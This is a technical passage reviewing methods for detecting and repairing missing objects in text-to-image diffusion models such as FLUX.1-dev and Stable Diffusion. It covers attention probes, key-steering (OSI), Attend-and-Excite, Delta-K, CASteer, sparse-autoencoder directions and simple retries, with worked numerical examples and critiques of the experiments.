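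A trained detector can extract more information from the attention maps than two summary statistics do. Cui and colleagues trained a small neural network on maps from FLUX.1-dev, using 15,000 prompts, to predict whether an image would score above or below the median on an automatic measure of quality. Its AUC was 0.62 after the first of 25 steps, 0.88 after the fifth and 0.91 after the tenth. These values don't measure how well the network would detect omissions, because a missing object can lower the quality score, but so can a distorted hand.

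### Choosing a detector

The probes need several hundred labelled examples from the model being probed, with both successes and failures for each object. The attention statistics need no trained classifier, but setting a threshold for them also takes labelled examples. Like steering, both methods require access to the running network.

These detection methods need little computation. For each concept, a probe needs one dot product per head, or 300 per step for the best 300 heads. An attention map needs one per image patch in each head, or 4,096 per head for a 1,024 × 1,024 image. The image generator computes these products anyway, but fast attention software usually doesn't store them. Even the network of Cui and colleagues took 0.05 seconds per prediction, compared with 14.70 seconds for a full image.

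The attention statistics work earlier, at the second step, while the probes are most reliable once objects have begun to form. But the attention statistics are much less accurate. An AUC can't be compared directly with a percentage of correct answers, but an example can illustrate the difference. FLUX.1-dev draws both objects for 81% of two-object prompts, so about one object in ten is missing. If a probe is right 91% of the time for both missing and present objects, then out of 100 objects it detects 9 of the 10 missing ones and raises 8 false alarms. A detector with an AUC of 0.78 and a typical ROC curve might detect 7 and raise 26 false alarms. Such a detector is only useful if acting on a false alarm does little harm.

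Checking the running estimate of the image is a strong alternative. In *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) built a detector that receives this estimate, the attention map and the name of the object. They used 45,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, with up to seven objects per prompt. After 5 of 50 steps, the detector caught 50% of the missing objects and correctly passed 90% of the present ones. After 25 steps, the figures were 77% and 93%. The image estimate mattered far more than attention at that point, since the detector still caught 75% of the missing objects without the attention maps but only 62% without the estimate.

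Betti and colleagues used the detector to abandon failing images and start again from different noise. Restarting often works. When prompts named four objects, Stable Diffusion 2 drew all of them in only 31% of its images, but for 80% of those prompts at least one of 11 attempts was complete. In simulations, checking at step 5 cut the time to get a complete image by 38%, compared with 14% for checking at step 25. The earlier check misses more omissions, but it stops attempts after only a tenth of the steps.

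Wang and colleagues' method also relies on an image. It uses the attention statistics to decide when to intervene, but to find out what is missing, it generates a preview with a quarter of the usual steps and shows it to a vision-language model, an AI model that can answer questions about pictures. This model lists the phrases from the prompt that are missing or wrong. On 200 complex samples, its lists closely matched those of human annotators, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.91 (the number of phrases on both lists divided by the number on either). The model therefore judges pictures well, but this test doesn't show that a shortened run leaves out the same things as a full one. The preview also requires extra computation, and the whole method, including the repair, took up to 1.79 times as long as ordinary generation.

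Previews can reveal problems that the probes were not built to find. For example, the vision-language model is instructed not to count an opaque plastic bottle as a "transparent glass bottle". Baek and colleagues, by contrast, labelled only objects, because a missing attribute is hard to separate from the object it belongs to. An unprompted concept, such as the silver spoon, has no key to probe and no attention map to measure.

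Previews can also be fast. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models*, wanted to check videos at every step, but one video model's standard decoder took about 4 seconds each time. They replaced it with a tiny network that makes rough previews, then used an existing model to score how well each preview matched the prompt. Previewing and scoring together took 39.2 milliseconds, and on average the system reached a verdict by step 10 or 11 of 50. But the score covers the whole prompt, so it doesn't identify which object is missing.

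### Is the model aware of the omission?

Baek and colleagues write that the model has an "internal awareness of missing concepts". The probes support only the weaker claim that an observer can read from the keys whether an object is missing, which is enough for detection. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the property of interest, and that later layers may never use the information the probe finds.

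How accurately a probe can read information from a model's activations does not reliably show whether the model uses that information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image classifier to count black shapes, then used probes to read the count from its tokens. To test whether the classifier used those tokens, they copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another, a technique called activation patching. In the final layers, the probes could read the count from the tokens for the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but swapping these tokens did not change the classifier's answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, yet swapping a token could change the answer from one to two.

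The omission signal in FLUX.1-dev has several possible explanations. The key for "bowl" may only record that the image has no bowl. The unusual key may also help cause the omission, if it matches the image patches poorly. Or the network may use the signal to add the missing object, which comes closest to "awareness". If it does, the mechanism is unreliable, because in failed images the signal persists but the object never appears.

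The network uses the keys, but the difference that a probe detects might not line up with any patch's query, and then it wouldn't change the attention scores. Baek and colleagues have evidence that the difference affects the image. They regenerated 100 failed images while pushing the keys of the missing object's word further in the direction of the omission signal. The object appeared in 70% of the new images, compared with 14% when they pushed the keys of objects that were already present. So pushing keys in this direction can affect whether an object appears, and the effect depends on which word's keys are pushed. This doesn't establish that the network uses the signal in the same way without intervention.

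Amnesic probing, as described in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), would be a closer test. It removes the information a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Earlier work with this method found that a probe's accuracy need not match how important the information is to the task. In an image generator, researchers could remove the omission signal from the keys during ordinary sampling. If more objects then went missing, the network would normally be using the signal to help complete the picture. If nothing changed, the signal would probably be a by-product.

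Weak attention is also hard to interpret because it could be either a cause or an effect of the omission. Patches that show no trace of a bowl may match the word poorly because the bowl is missing. The warning at the second step doesn't show which causes the other, since the starting noise could cause both.

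## Amplifying the omission signal

Baek and colleagues also use the difference between the keys of missing and present objects as a steering vector, in a method they call Omission Signal Intervention (OSI). During the first half of sampling, OSI pushes the key of "bowl" further towards the keys of objects that went missing. Counterintuitively, this makes the bowl more likely to appear.

### Computing the shift

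OSI reuses the labelled keys from the probe experiments. In each attention head, the researchers average the keys of objects that were absent from the final image and subtract the average for objects that were present:

δ = mean(k | absent) − mean(k | present).

Scaling this difference to length 1 gives the direction:

θ = δ / ‖δ‖.

When the model generates a new image, OSI changes the key of each token that names a requested object:

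k ← k + ασθ.

This is the steering equation with one extra factor, σ, the standard deviation of the labelled keys along θ. Keys vary more in some heads than in others, so multiplying by σ scales the shift to each head and allows a single strength α to work for all of them.

As an invented example, suppose each key has only two numbers, and the keys of absent objects average (2, 1) while those of present objects average (−1, −3). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so θ = (0.6, 0.8). With σ = 0.5 and α = 5, the key moves by 2.5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1.5, 2.0).

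Suppose an image patch has the query (1, 0.5) and the key of "bowl" starts at (2, 1), the average for absent objects. Their dot product is 2.5, and dividing by √2 gives a score of 1.77. The shift moves the key to (3.5, 3.0) and doubles the score to 3.54. If "strawberry" also has a score of 3.54 and all other tokens have negligible weight, the weight of "bowl" rises from 0.15 to 0.5.

For any query q, the score changes by

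ασ(q·θ) / √d.

For a patch with the query (−1, 0.5), the score for "bowl" would fall by 0.35.

OSI computes a single direction for each head from 71 kinds of object together, so it applies the same shift to "bowl" and "giraffe". Konovalova and colleagues instead compute a separate vector for every concept. Because OSI's directions aren't specific to particular objects, an operator can apply them to objects that were not in the labelled data. According to Greenberg, each token in FLUX.1 has 3,072 numbers, or 128 for each of the 24 heads in a layer, so OSI needs to store only about 38,700 numbers for 300 heads.

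The complete procedure for FLUX.1-dev is as follows:

1. Generate images from two-object prompts. Record each object's key in every head during the middle steps, and label it by whether the object is in the finished image.
2. Train a probe for each head and keep the 300 heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out examples.
3. Compute θ and σ for each of these heads.
4. In a new prompt, find the tokens that name the requested objects.
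5. During the first 15 of 30 sampling steps, add ασθ to the keys of those tokens in the 300 heads, with α = 5.
6. Run the remaining 15 steps without any change.

OSI uses the probes only to choose the heads. It doesn't run them on the new image, and it starts at the first step, before their results would be available.

### Before or after normalisation

In attention code for FLUX.1 on Hugging Face, each head computes its keys, normalises them and then rotates them to encode each token's position before comparing them with the queries. Greenberg found that all text tokens in FLUX.1 have the position (0, 0, 0), so rotation leaves their keys unchanged. It therefore makes no difference whether the shift comes before or after rotation.

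The order does matter for normalisation, which divides a key by the root mean square of its numbers and multiplies the result by learned factors, giving keys similar lengths. In the example, the score of 3.54 holds only if the shift comes after normalisation. If the shift came first, and the learned factors were all 1, normalisation would turn the original key (2, 1) into (1.26, 0.63) and the shifted key (3.5, 3.0) into (1.07, 0.92). The shift would slightly lower the patch's score, from 1.12 to 1.08.

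A shift before normalisation can only turn the key towards θ, so the effect levels off as α grows. A shift after normalisation can make the key longer than any the network normally produces. The paper's equations don't specify the order, so a strength of 5 is ambiguous on its own. Anyone repeating the method should record and shift the keys at the same point as Baek and colleagues' released code does.

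### Which words to shift

For prompts that only list objects, simple rules identify the tokens to shift. For freely worded prompts, Baek and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, copy out the words for visible objects. OSI shifts the tokens for all of these words, including those for objects the image generator would have drawn anyway.

When an image of a blue bowl is missing the colour, the method can shift "blue", "bowl" or both. The researchers compared these options on T2I-CompBench, a set of test prompts including objects with particular colours, shapes and textures. On FLUX.1-dev, shifting both kinds of word worked best in all three categories. For shapes, the score rose from 0.500 to 0.521 when only the object words were shifted, to 0.544 with only the attribute words and to 0.582 with both. For colours, shifting only the object words lowered the score from 0.792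 to 0.768, perhaps because strengthening the object word made the colour word relatively weaker. But Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium doesn't fit that explanation, because its best colour score came from shifting the object words alone.

The directions came only from objects, but they also produced gains for attribute words. The keys of missing bowls and missing giraffes apparently share something that also matters for the word "square". This shared component could be a general sign that the picture doesn't yet show what a word describes, or simply a direction that makes image patches attend more to any word.

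### Which heads to change

Baek and colleagues tested the choice of heads on FLUX.1-dev with prompts for two to six objects. The two-object prompts came from GenEval, a standard test of whether image generators follow prompts. They wrote the longer prompts in the same style, including one for a photo of a bowl, a bottle, a cup and three pieces of cutlery. They also tried other directions in the 300 chosen heads. The table gives the share of images that contained every requested object.

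| Intervention | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| OSI | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Learned direction, 300 least accurate heads | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Learned direction, 300 random heads | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Learned direction, all 1,368 heads | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Reversed direction, OSI's heads | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
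| Random direction, OSI's heads | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Shifting the 300 heads with the least accurate probes has no overall benefit. In these heads, the averages for absent and present objects probably differ mostly by chance, and scaling the difference to length 1 turns even a tiny difference into a full-sized shift. A random set of 300 heads would include about 66 of the best ones, which may explain the small benefit of shifting them.

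Changing all heads works about as well as OSI for two objects and slightly better for three, but clearly worse for longer lists. The 1,068 additional heads add little useful signal, and including them changes the network much more.

In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Baek and colleagues changed 100 of 576 heads, a slightly smaller share than in FLUX.1-dev. They chose these heads by the accuracy of the probes for the T5 tokens, since the CLIP tokens showed almost no omission signal. They attribute this model's smaller overall improvement to its weaker signal.

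### How strong and for how long

The strength α was 5 for FLUX.1-dev and 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The labelled data had equal numbers of absent and present objects, and in such data σ can't be less than half the distance between the average "present" key and the average "absent" key, because that distance itself spreads the keys out. (The σ of 0.5 in the invented example ignores this to keep the numbers small.) With α = 5, the key moves at least 2.5 times the distance between the averages. For a word whose object is about to go missing, this takes the key well beyond the typical "absent" key.

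Baek and colleagues chose α and the number of heads for FLUX.1-dev by trying combinations on the two-object prompts. Many combinations beat the unmodified model, but very strong shifts visibly damaged the images. Because they also report results on two-object prompts from GenEval, that score may slightly overstate the method's performance. The prompts with three to six objects are a fairer test of the settings.

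Timing matters more than the exact strength. In another comparison on two-object prompts, the unmodified FLUX.1-dev succeeded on 82%. Shifting the keys for only the first 5 steps raised this to 88%, for 10 steps to 91%, and for 15 steps to 92%. Shifting them for longer brought no further gain. More than half of the improvement comes from the first 5 steps, when the noise level is at or above 0.95 and the model sets the broad layout.

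OSI computes the direction from the middle steps, where the labels are more reliable, but also applies it at early steps. To test whether this mismatch did harm, the researchers left the early steps unmodified and shifted the keys only in the part of the interval that the labelled data covered. Accuracy dropped from 92% to 83%, close to the unmodified model's 81% in that experiment.

Baek and colleagues also tried a separate direction for every step. Over the full interval this reached 87%, worse than the single direction, which they attribute to the unreliable early labels. In the part of the interval with better labels, separate directions and a single one did about equally well (84% and 83%). Separate directions also take more storage, and the operator has to recompute them if the number of sampling steps changes.

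That result may not apply to steering vectors from other sources. Konovalova and colleagues allow a different vector at each step, and they compare prompts that include a concept with prompts that don't. Their labels come from the prompts, so they are correct from the first step.

### Why pushing towards "absent" brings the object back

Part of the puzzle comes from the labels. "Absent" and "present" describe whether the object appears in the picture, and every key in the data came from a prompt that asked for the object. The direction θ leads from the typical key of a requested object that was drawn to the typical key of one that wasn't, so it doesn't turn a request for a bowl into a request for no bowl.

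Baek and colleagues explain the effect in terms of awareness. In their account, the model registers which objects are missing, and OSI exaggerates this signal until the model treats the omission as more serious than it is. They call this a "form of intentional hallucination", and on their conference poster they describe the model as being led "to perceive missing concepts as more critical".

The same idea works without any awareness, as a feedback loop. A thermostat with ice held against its sensor keeps heating a room that is already warm. The network may have learned a similar loop, relying more on a word while its object is missing and less once the object has taken shape. This would help during training, because a network that prioritizes unfinished parts of the caption can predict the image better. The probe results partly fit this account, since they indicate "absent" for every object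 at the start of sampling, and the signal fades as each object emerges. So θ may mean something like "not drawn yet", and OSI would keep the word in that state for longer.

A simpler explanation is that θ happens to point in roughly the same direction as the queries of many image patches. Moving a key along θ would then make those patches attend more to the word, so more information about the bowl would reach the picture. The network wouldn't need to respond to the omission itself, and any other way of raising attention to the word might work as well.

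Both explanations must start with attention, because the network uses keys only to compute attention scores. OSI doesn't change the value of "bowl", which is the information other tokens receive from it. In the layer where the shift takes place, OSI can only change how much of that information they receive. It is still an open question whether θ has this effect because it signals an omission.

The usual form of OSI does not favour the neglected word over the others. For a given patch and head, it adds the same amount, ασ(q·θ)/√d, to the attention logit of every shifted word, provided the shift comes after normalisation. If "strawberry" gets seven times the weight of "bowl" before the shift, it still does afterwards. Both words draw attention away from the other tokens, including the 4,096 image tokens of a large picture. OSI may help because the bowl needs some minimum of attention, while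 the strawberry already has enough.

*Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, which examines FLUX and similar models, supports the idea that text receives too little attention. It attributes poor agreement between prompts and pictures partly to image tokens far outnumbering text tokens, which suppresses attention between the two. Its method, TACA, rescales this attention for the text as a whole, without any omission signal. In tests by Baek and colleagues, TACA also improved most of the object scores, but usually by less than OSI. This suggests that a general boost to the text can provide part of the benefit.

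### What the control experiments can tell apart

Reversing the direction gives the clearest result. For six objects, accuracy falls from 0.18 to 0.02, and it also falls for every shorter list. The learned direction is therefore connected to whether objects appear. But both explanations predict this, because a reversed shift would weaken a "not drawn yet" signal and would also lower the word's attention scores if θ points along the patches' queries.

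The random direction's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that OSI works only by signalling an omission. For six objects, the random direction raises accuracy from 0.18 to 0.30, while the learned direction raises it to 0.40. The random direction therefore achieves more than half of the gain without any information about which objects went missing. For lists of other lengths, it achieves between a quarter and just under half of the gain. Averaged over all five lengths, it accounts for about 40%.

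Softmax may explain why a random push helps at all. Suppose the push raises a word's score by 1.5 for half of the patches and lowers it by 1.5 for the other half. If the word's share of attention is small, its weight grows about 4.5-fold in the first half and shrinks to about 0.22 times its original size in the second, so on average it more than doubles. Random shifts can therefore increase a word's total attention. The choice of heads would also matter, since some have little influence on the picture.

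*Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) may offer a parallel for success without a learned omission signal. Its method brings out rare concepts in models with joint attention and needs no further training or data, so it can't rely on a direction computed from labelled failures. The parallel is loose, because rare concepts and ordinary omissions are different problems.

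The random control also has a weakness. Baek and colleagues write that they drew its directions from a normal distribution, but they don't mention scaling them to length 1. Without scaling, a random vector of 128 numbers would be about 11 times as long as θ. The two directions would then have been compared at very different strengths, and a comparison at equal strength could favour the random direction more or less.

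The paper also gives neither error bars nor the number of prompts for the longer lists. If each score came from 100 images, chance could easily explain the gap between 0.30 and 0.40, but not the drop from 0.18 to 0.02. But the learned direction did beat the random one for all five lengths, which would happen only about once in 32 experiments if the two were equally good. So the learned direction is probably better than the random one, but it is uncertain by how much.

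In the experiment with 100 failed images, shifting the missing object's own word made the object appear in 70, while shifting the words for objects already present did so in 14. This shows that OSI doesn't merely improve pictures in general. It doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because extra attention to "bowl" should also produce a bowl and not a spoon.

The researchers also ran the probes in this experiment, at the step where the shift ended. Shifting the missing object's word raised the estimated probability that the object was present from 0.292 to 0.658, while shifting the other words raised it only to 0.298. OSI pushes the key towards "absent", but the key also reflects the picture, so the rise makes sense if the bowl had begun to form by then. The probabilities therefore confirm that the repair was under way, but they don't show how it began.

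Attention measurements from ordinary sampling complicate both accounts. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, missing concepts receive less attention on average than concepts that appear. If a key in the "absent" state always attracted attention, missing concepts should receive more. The queries could explain the difference. Patches that show part of a bowl may match the word "bowl" well whatever state its key is in. A missing bowl has no such patches, so its word could receive little attention even if θ itself attracts some. This is a guess, because Baek and colleagues don't report how their shift changes the attention weights.

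More attention also doesn't necessarily mean more influence. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examined FLUX.2, a later model whose text encoder wraps each prompt in a fixed template. Over 553 GenEval prompts, 92% of the attention from image to text went to template tokens. The prompt's own words received only 1.6% of all attention from image patches, yet they determine what the picture should show. The percentages don't apply to FLUX.1, which has a different text encoder and no such template, but they show that a word can matter a great deal while receiving very little direct attention.

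Some of a word's influence on the image may also be indirect. In joint attention, other text tokens have queries too, so shifting the key for "bowl" changes how much information they receive from it. They can then pass that information to the image in later layers. None of the control experiments separates this indirect effect from the effect of image patches attending directly to "bowl".

A control that uses no direction at all would test the simpler explanation more directly. Researchers could add the same constant to every image patch's score for "bowl", in the same 300 heads and 15 steps, and choose the constant so that the word's average attention matches its level under OSI. If this recovered as many objects as OSI, the omission signal would be just one way to raise attention. If it recovered fewer, researchers could check whether the patches that respond most to the learned direction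 are where the missing object later appears.

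## Strengthening the missing concept through its own direction

Raising attention to a neglected word without a steering vector predates OSI. In 2023, Chefer and colleagues did this for Stable Diffusion with Attend-and-Excite. OSI shifts the key of "bowl", while Attend-and-Excite leaves all keys unchanged and adjusts the noisy image until the queries of some patches match "bowl" better. Neither method uses anything specific to bowls. More recent methods compute a direction for the particular concept, and some can add a concept that isn't in the prompt.

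### Raising attention to a neglected word

At each step in the first half of sampling, Attend-and-Excite runs the U-Net once and averages its attention maps on a grid of 16 × 16 patches. It smooths the map of each requested object, because one strong patch may reflect only a fragment, such as an outline that resembles part of an animal. If A_s is the smoothed map for word s, the loss is

L = max_s (1 − max A_s).

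The loss depends only on the word with the lowest peak. If "strawberry" peaks at 0.7 and "bowl" at 0.2, the loss is 0.8, and only a higher peak for "bowl" can reduce it. The method then moves the noisy image z a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

z' = z − η∇L.

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to z, and η is the size of the move. At the start of sampling, the method repeats the update until every word's peak reaches at least 0.05. It does the same after 10 and 20 of the 50 steps, with minimums of 0.5 and 0.8. Chefer and colleagues raised the minimum gradually because too many updates can make z unlike anything the U-Net was trained on, which leads to incoherent pictures.

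In a survey of 65 people comparing Attend-and-Excite with plain Stable Diffusion and two other methods, Attend-and-Excite received 90.7% of the votes for pairs of animals and over 77% for other pairs. Later tests on longer lists gave mixed results. When Chang and colleagues had people judge Stable Diffusion 2.1 images of three objects, the share judged correct rose from 14.0% to 34.3% with Attend-and-Excite. Wang and Lin (2026), in *Training-free Conditional Object Composition for Multi-object Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, tested SDXL on six objects that occur together in real photographs. The success rate was 19.2% without Attend-and-Excite and 21.2% with it, a smaller difference than the variation between random seeds. Because of memory limits, they used only some of the attention layers, which may have weakened the method.

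Wang and colleagues object to the whole approach, arguing that if the attention for a missing concept is weak and irregular, amplifying it only produces a stronger irregular pattern. This is a good argument against multiplying the attention weights. If four patches give "bowl" weights of 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01, doubling them still doesn't single out a place for the bowl. But the argument fits Attend-and-Excite less well, because its loss penalizes the lack of a strong peak and the gradient can create one. In an example from Chefer and colleagues, the attention for a missing frog lay on irrelevant parts of the picture, but with Attend-and-Excite it fell on a newly drawn frog.

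The objection applies better to TACA, the method from *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, which multiplies every score between an image patch and a text token by 1.2 during the first 3 of 30 steps. This strengthens words that already have high scores. In a patch that scores "strawberry" at 2 and "bowl" at 0, the strawberry's score rises to 2.4 and the bowl's stays at 0, so the bowl's share of the attention between the two words falls from 0.12 to 0.08. TACA still improved FLUX.1-dev's scores for colours, shapes, textures and positions, perhaps because the text as a whole gains influence over the layout. It also produced oddities such as a bowl floating in the air, which the researchers reduced by training a small add-on to the weights with 10,000 captioned images. The add-on alone barely changed the model's scores, so the gains came mainly from the rescaling.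 *PLADIS* (2025) sharpens attention in models with cross-attention by exaggerating the difference between ordinary attention and a sparse version, in which low weights become exactly zero. This needs no extra runs of the network, but a word that is weak in every patch would probably lose even more attention.

### Delta-K: a direction for the missing words

Wang and colleagues' Delta-K builds a vector only for the missing concepts. It starts with the quarter-length preview, in which a vision-language model identifies which concepts are present and which are missing. For example, the preview might show a yellow strawberry but no blue bowl.

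Delta-K then makes a second prompt in which placeholders replace the words "blue bowl". The placeholders are tokens with no content of their own, such as those that fill up the unused part of a prompt. In each attention layer, a matrix turns the activations of the text tokens into keys. Delta-K records the input to this matrix for both prompts and subtracts one from the other:

ΔK = K_input(prompt) − K_input(masked prompt).

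In the final run, it adds αΔK to the input of the same matrix during the first 10 steps. The matrix is linear, so the shift moves the keys by α times the difference between the original and masked keys. If "bowl" has the key k and its placeholder has the key m, the new key is

k' = k + α(k − m).

The effect on attention follows directly. If a patch's score is s_k with "bowl" and s_m with the placeholder, its new score with "bowl" is

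s_k + α(s_k − s_m).

With α = 0.5, if a patch scores 2 with "bowl" and 1 with the placeholder, its "bowl" score rises to 2.5. If the scores are 1 and 2 instead, its "bowl" score falls to 0.5. The word therefore gains attention where it already matches better than the meaningless placeholder, and loses attention elsewhere. Unlike OSI, which shifts the words for all requested objects, Delta-K targets the missing ones, so "bowl" can gain attention relative to "strawberry".

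The formula also shows that Delta-K is closer to rescaling than Wang and colleagues suggest. Within a single layer, it magnifies a contrast that the patches already have, so an irregular contrast stays irregular. Unlike plain multiplication, however, subtracting s_m removes the part of the score that any token would receive. As sampling continues, the image changes and the queries change with it, so the attention can become more orderly after the first shifts. In the example of the missing white dog, the scattered attention settled in one place with Delta-K.

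The formula is exact for a U-Net, where the text encoder's vectors don't depend on the image. With joint attention, the text tokens pick up information from the image, and the two prompts may lead to different images. ΔK then includes some of the difference between the two developing images as well as the meaning of "blue bowl". In FLUX.1, because of normalisation, the shift also changes the key's direction more than its length.

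Delta-K chooses α separately at each step. It takes the average attention map of the concepts that were present in the preview, then looks for the α that brings the missing concept's map closest to it:

L(α) = ‖A_missing(α) − A_present‖².

An optimiser adjusts α up to 100 times per step. Once the missing concept receives about as much attention as the others, a larger α would increase the loss, so the shift stays moderate. However, the comparison is crude because A_present peaks where the other objects are, while the bowl should appear somewhere else. α is a single number, so it can't move the bowl's attention to a chosen place, but comparing two maps that shouldn't coincide may still give a poor value for α. Comparing only their average levels would avoid this. There is also no target if every concept in the prompt is missing.

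For SDXL, the upper limit on α is only 0.03. Even a patch that scores "bowl" 5 points above the placeholder gains at most 0.15, which raises the word's weight by about 16% before softmax rescales the weights. Delta-K also changes just one block of SDXL's U-Net. Its gains therefore come from many small changes in the early steps. (For Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, the limit is 3.)

Wang and colleagues tested simpler versions of the method on complex prompts with SDXL. Adding the missing words to the prompt a second time gave about a quarter of the full method's improvement. Steering at a constant strength gave about a third, and steadily reducing the strength gave more than half. They report only one constant strength, 0.01, so a better value might have narrowed the gap. Steering for five steps gave about 70% of the improvement from ten, and steering until the end of sampling did slightly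 worse than stopping after ten.

They also argue that ΔK leaves the other objects alone because two unrelated high-dimensional vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular. That is plausible for a strawberry and a bowl, but less convincing for a black dog and a white dog, since the patches that show one dog should respond to much of what describes the other. In their example, the attention for the black dog stayed the same, but one picture isn't enough to establish the general claim.

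Delta-K requires access to the running network and a vision-language model, but no labelled images or training. It takes up to 1.79 times as long as ordinary sampling. The preview accounts for 0.25 times the ordinary sampling time, and most of the remaining extra time presumably goes to the vision-language model and the search for α. In the same comparison, CountGen, a method for drawing the right number of objects, took up to 6.63 times as long as ordinary sampling.

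### Adding a concept the prompt never mentions

Delta-K has no words to mask when the prompt doesn't mention the concept, such as a silver spoon that the operator wants in every picture of food. Adding "with a silver spoon" to the user's prompt is worth trying first, but it makes the list of objects longer, and longer lists fail more often. It also doesn't let the operator finely adjust how prominent the spoon is.

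Steering can supply the concept without the words, but the vector has to carry the content itself. Shifting keys isn't enough because a key only controls how much information flows from a token, and more attention won't produce a spoon if no token contains anything about spoons.

Gaintseva, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, add it to the output of cross-attention, which is the information that each patch receives from the text. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, for example "a bowl of soup with a silver spoon" and "a bowl of soup". The model generates an image from each prompt, and they record the cross-attention outputs in every layer i at every step t. They average the outputs over all patches, and over all pairs if there are several, then take the difference:

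v_it = mean(c_it | with concept) − mean(c_it | without concept).

After normalising v_it, they add it to the output c of every patch in a new image:

c' = renorm(c + αv_it).

The function renorm scales the result back to the original length of c. For example, if c = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and α = 5, the sum is (8, 4), and rescaling it to length 5 gives about (4.5, 2.2). A larger α turns the output further towards v without making it longer, and with a very large α every patch would receive almost nothing except the concept.

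The method needs little data because the model makes its own examples from a few prompts. SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, can produce the vectors for SDXL in a single sampling step, and the one vector for each layer is used at every step. But if the model often leaves out the spoon when the prompt asks for it, the averages will contain little information about spoons. The operator should then discard the failed images or optimise a vector on pictures from elsewhere, as Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues did.

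Averaging over patches should make styles and moods easier to add than small objects. A spoon might change the output by 10 units in 5% of the patches, contributing 0.5 to the average. If the same words also make the whole picture slightly more like a studio photograph, by 1 unit in every patch, that contributes 1. The vector would then capture more of the photographic style than of the spoon. It also contains no information about where the spoon belongs, because it shifts every patch equally.

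Gaintseva and colleagues show example images in which the method adds apples or makes a scene happier, but they measure its performance mainly on removal, which is little evidence of how well it adds concepts. To remove a concept, they compute the dot product of v with each patch's output, which estimates how much of the concept is there, and subtract v in proportion. This works because the concept is already somewhere in the picture. When the method adds a missing spoon, it has no existing spoon to guide it, and the network still has to find a place for one, give it a shape and fit it into the scene.

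FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention output to change, so Konovalova and colleagues shift the activations of its text tokens at selected layers and steps. They also use pairs of prompts, about 20 for a concrete object. Changing a whole activation affects the token's value as well as its key, so tokens unrelated to a spoon can begin to pass on information about one. The researchers report that their method, SHIFT, can add or replace objects, but they too developed it mainly for removal. Both methods are reasonable candidates for adding the spoon, though an operator would have to measure how often the spoon appears.

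### Finding a direction in a sparse autoencoder

Paired prompts give one vector per concept, and that vector may mix the concept with whatever tends to accompany it. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns thousands of directions in advance, with the aim that each stands for one recognisable thing. It rewrites an activation x as a long list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

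x ≈ b + z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + z_m·d_m.

Each d_i is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and b is a constant vector. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding activations accurately and keeps most of the numbers at zero. The activation for a patch of red cloth might then need only a few directions, perhaps one for red and one for folds in fabric. To steer towards red, an operator adds the direction for red to the patch's activation.

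The hard part is finding the right direction among thousands of unlabelled ones. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected the 64 image patches that activated each direction most strongly, each from a different image. SigLIP 2, a model that represents pictures and text in a common space, turned the patches into vectors, and a weighted average of those vectors summarised each direction. When a user types "red dress", the system picks the direction whose patches fit the words best. This can return a direction for dresses in general, so the researchers also tried subtracting the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" before searching, which leaves mostly the colour.

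After the search, the system regenerates the image from the same prompt and noise. It adds the chosen direction at every sampling step, but only to patches within the object, which another model has outlined in the original image. The tests covered 100 attributes, including colours, materials and patterns, in ten scenes each. For comparison, the researchers built a vector from the activations of two images, one made from the original prompt and one from a prompt that asked for the attribute. A single direction from the best autoencoders achieved 78% to 86% of that vector's improvement, depending on the image generator. The average across all 15 autoencoders tested for each generator was 69% to 82%. Subtracting the object's name helped in every case.

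The percentages are somewhat optimistic. For every image, the researchers chose the steering strength that gave the highest score, which an operator could do only by generating several versions. SigLIP 2 both selected the directions and scored the results, so the score may favour directions that SigLIP 2 rates more highly than a person would. Limiting the shift to the object still changed the rest of the picture, because patches exchange information through attention. In one example, doubling the strength didn't improve the requested attribute any further but nearly doubled the change outside the object.

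More importantly, every test changed an object that was already in the picture. This is useful if the image shows a bowl in the wrong colour, but Xu and colleagues' results don't show whether the method can create a missing bowl. They do cite earlier work on steering image generators with sparse autoencoders, including Kim and Ghadiyaram's *Concept Steerers* (2025). To add a spoon, an operator would also have to choose the patches where it should go. That takes extra work, but it gives the operator control over position, which shifting every patch does not.

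The method needs no new data for each concept once the autoencoder is trained, but training a good one takes considerable work. Xu and colleagues trained 150 and found that accurate reconstruction poorly predicts usefulness. One autoencoder reproduced 99.97% of the variation in the activations but used only 1.5% of its directions, which left few to search. If the search finds no patches that resemble a silver spoon, paired prompts are the better choice.

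### Repairs that need no steering vector

Trying again with new noise is the simplest repair, and slower methods should have to outperform it. If SDXL draws all six requested objects in 19.2% of images and attempts are independent, three attempts will produce at least one complete image 47% of the time. Retrying helps less in practice because some prompts are much harder than others. In the four-object tests by Betti and colleagues, 11 independent attempts with a 31% success rate would have completed 98% of the prompts, but the actual figure was 80%.

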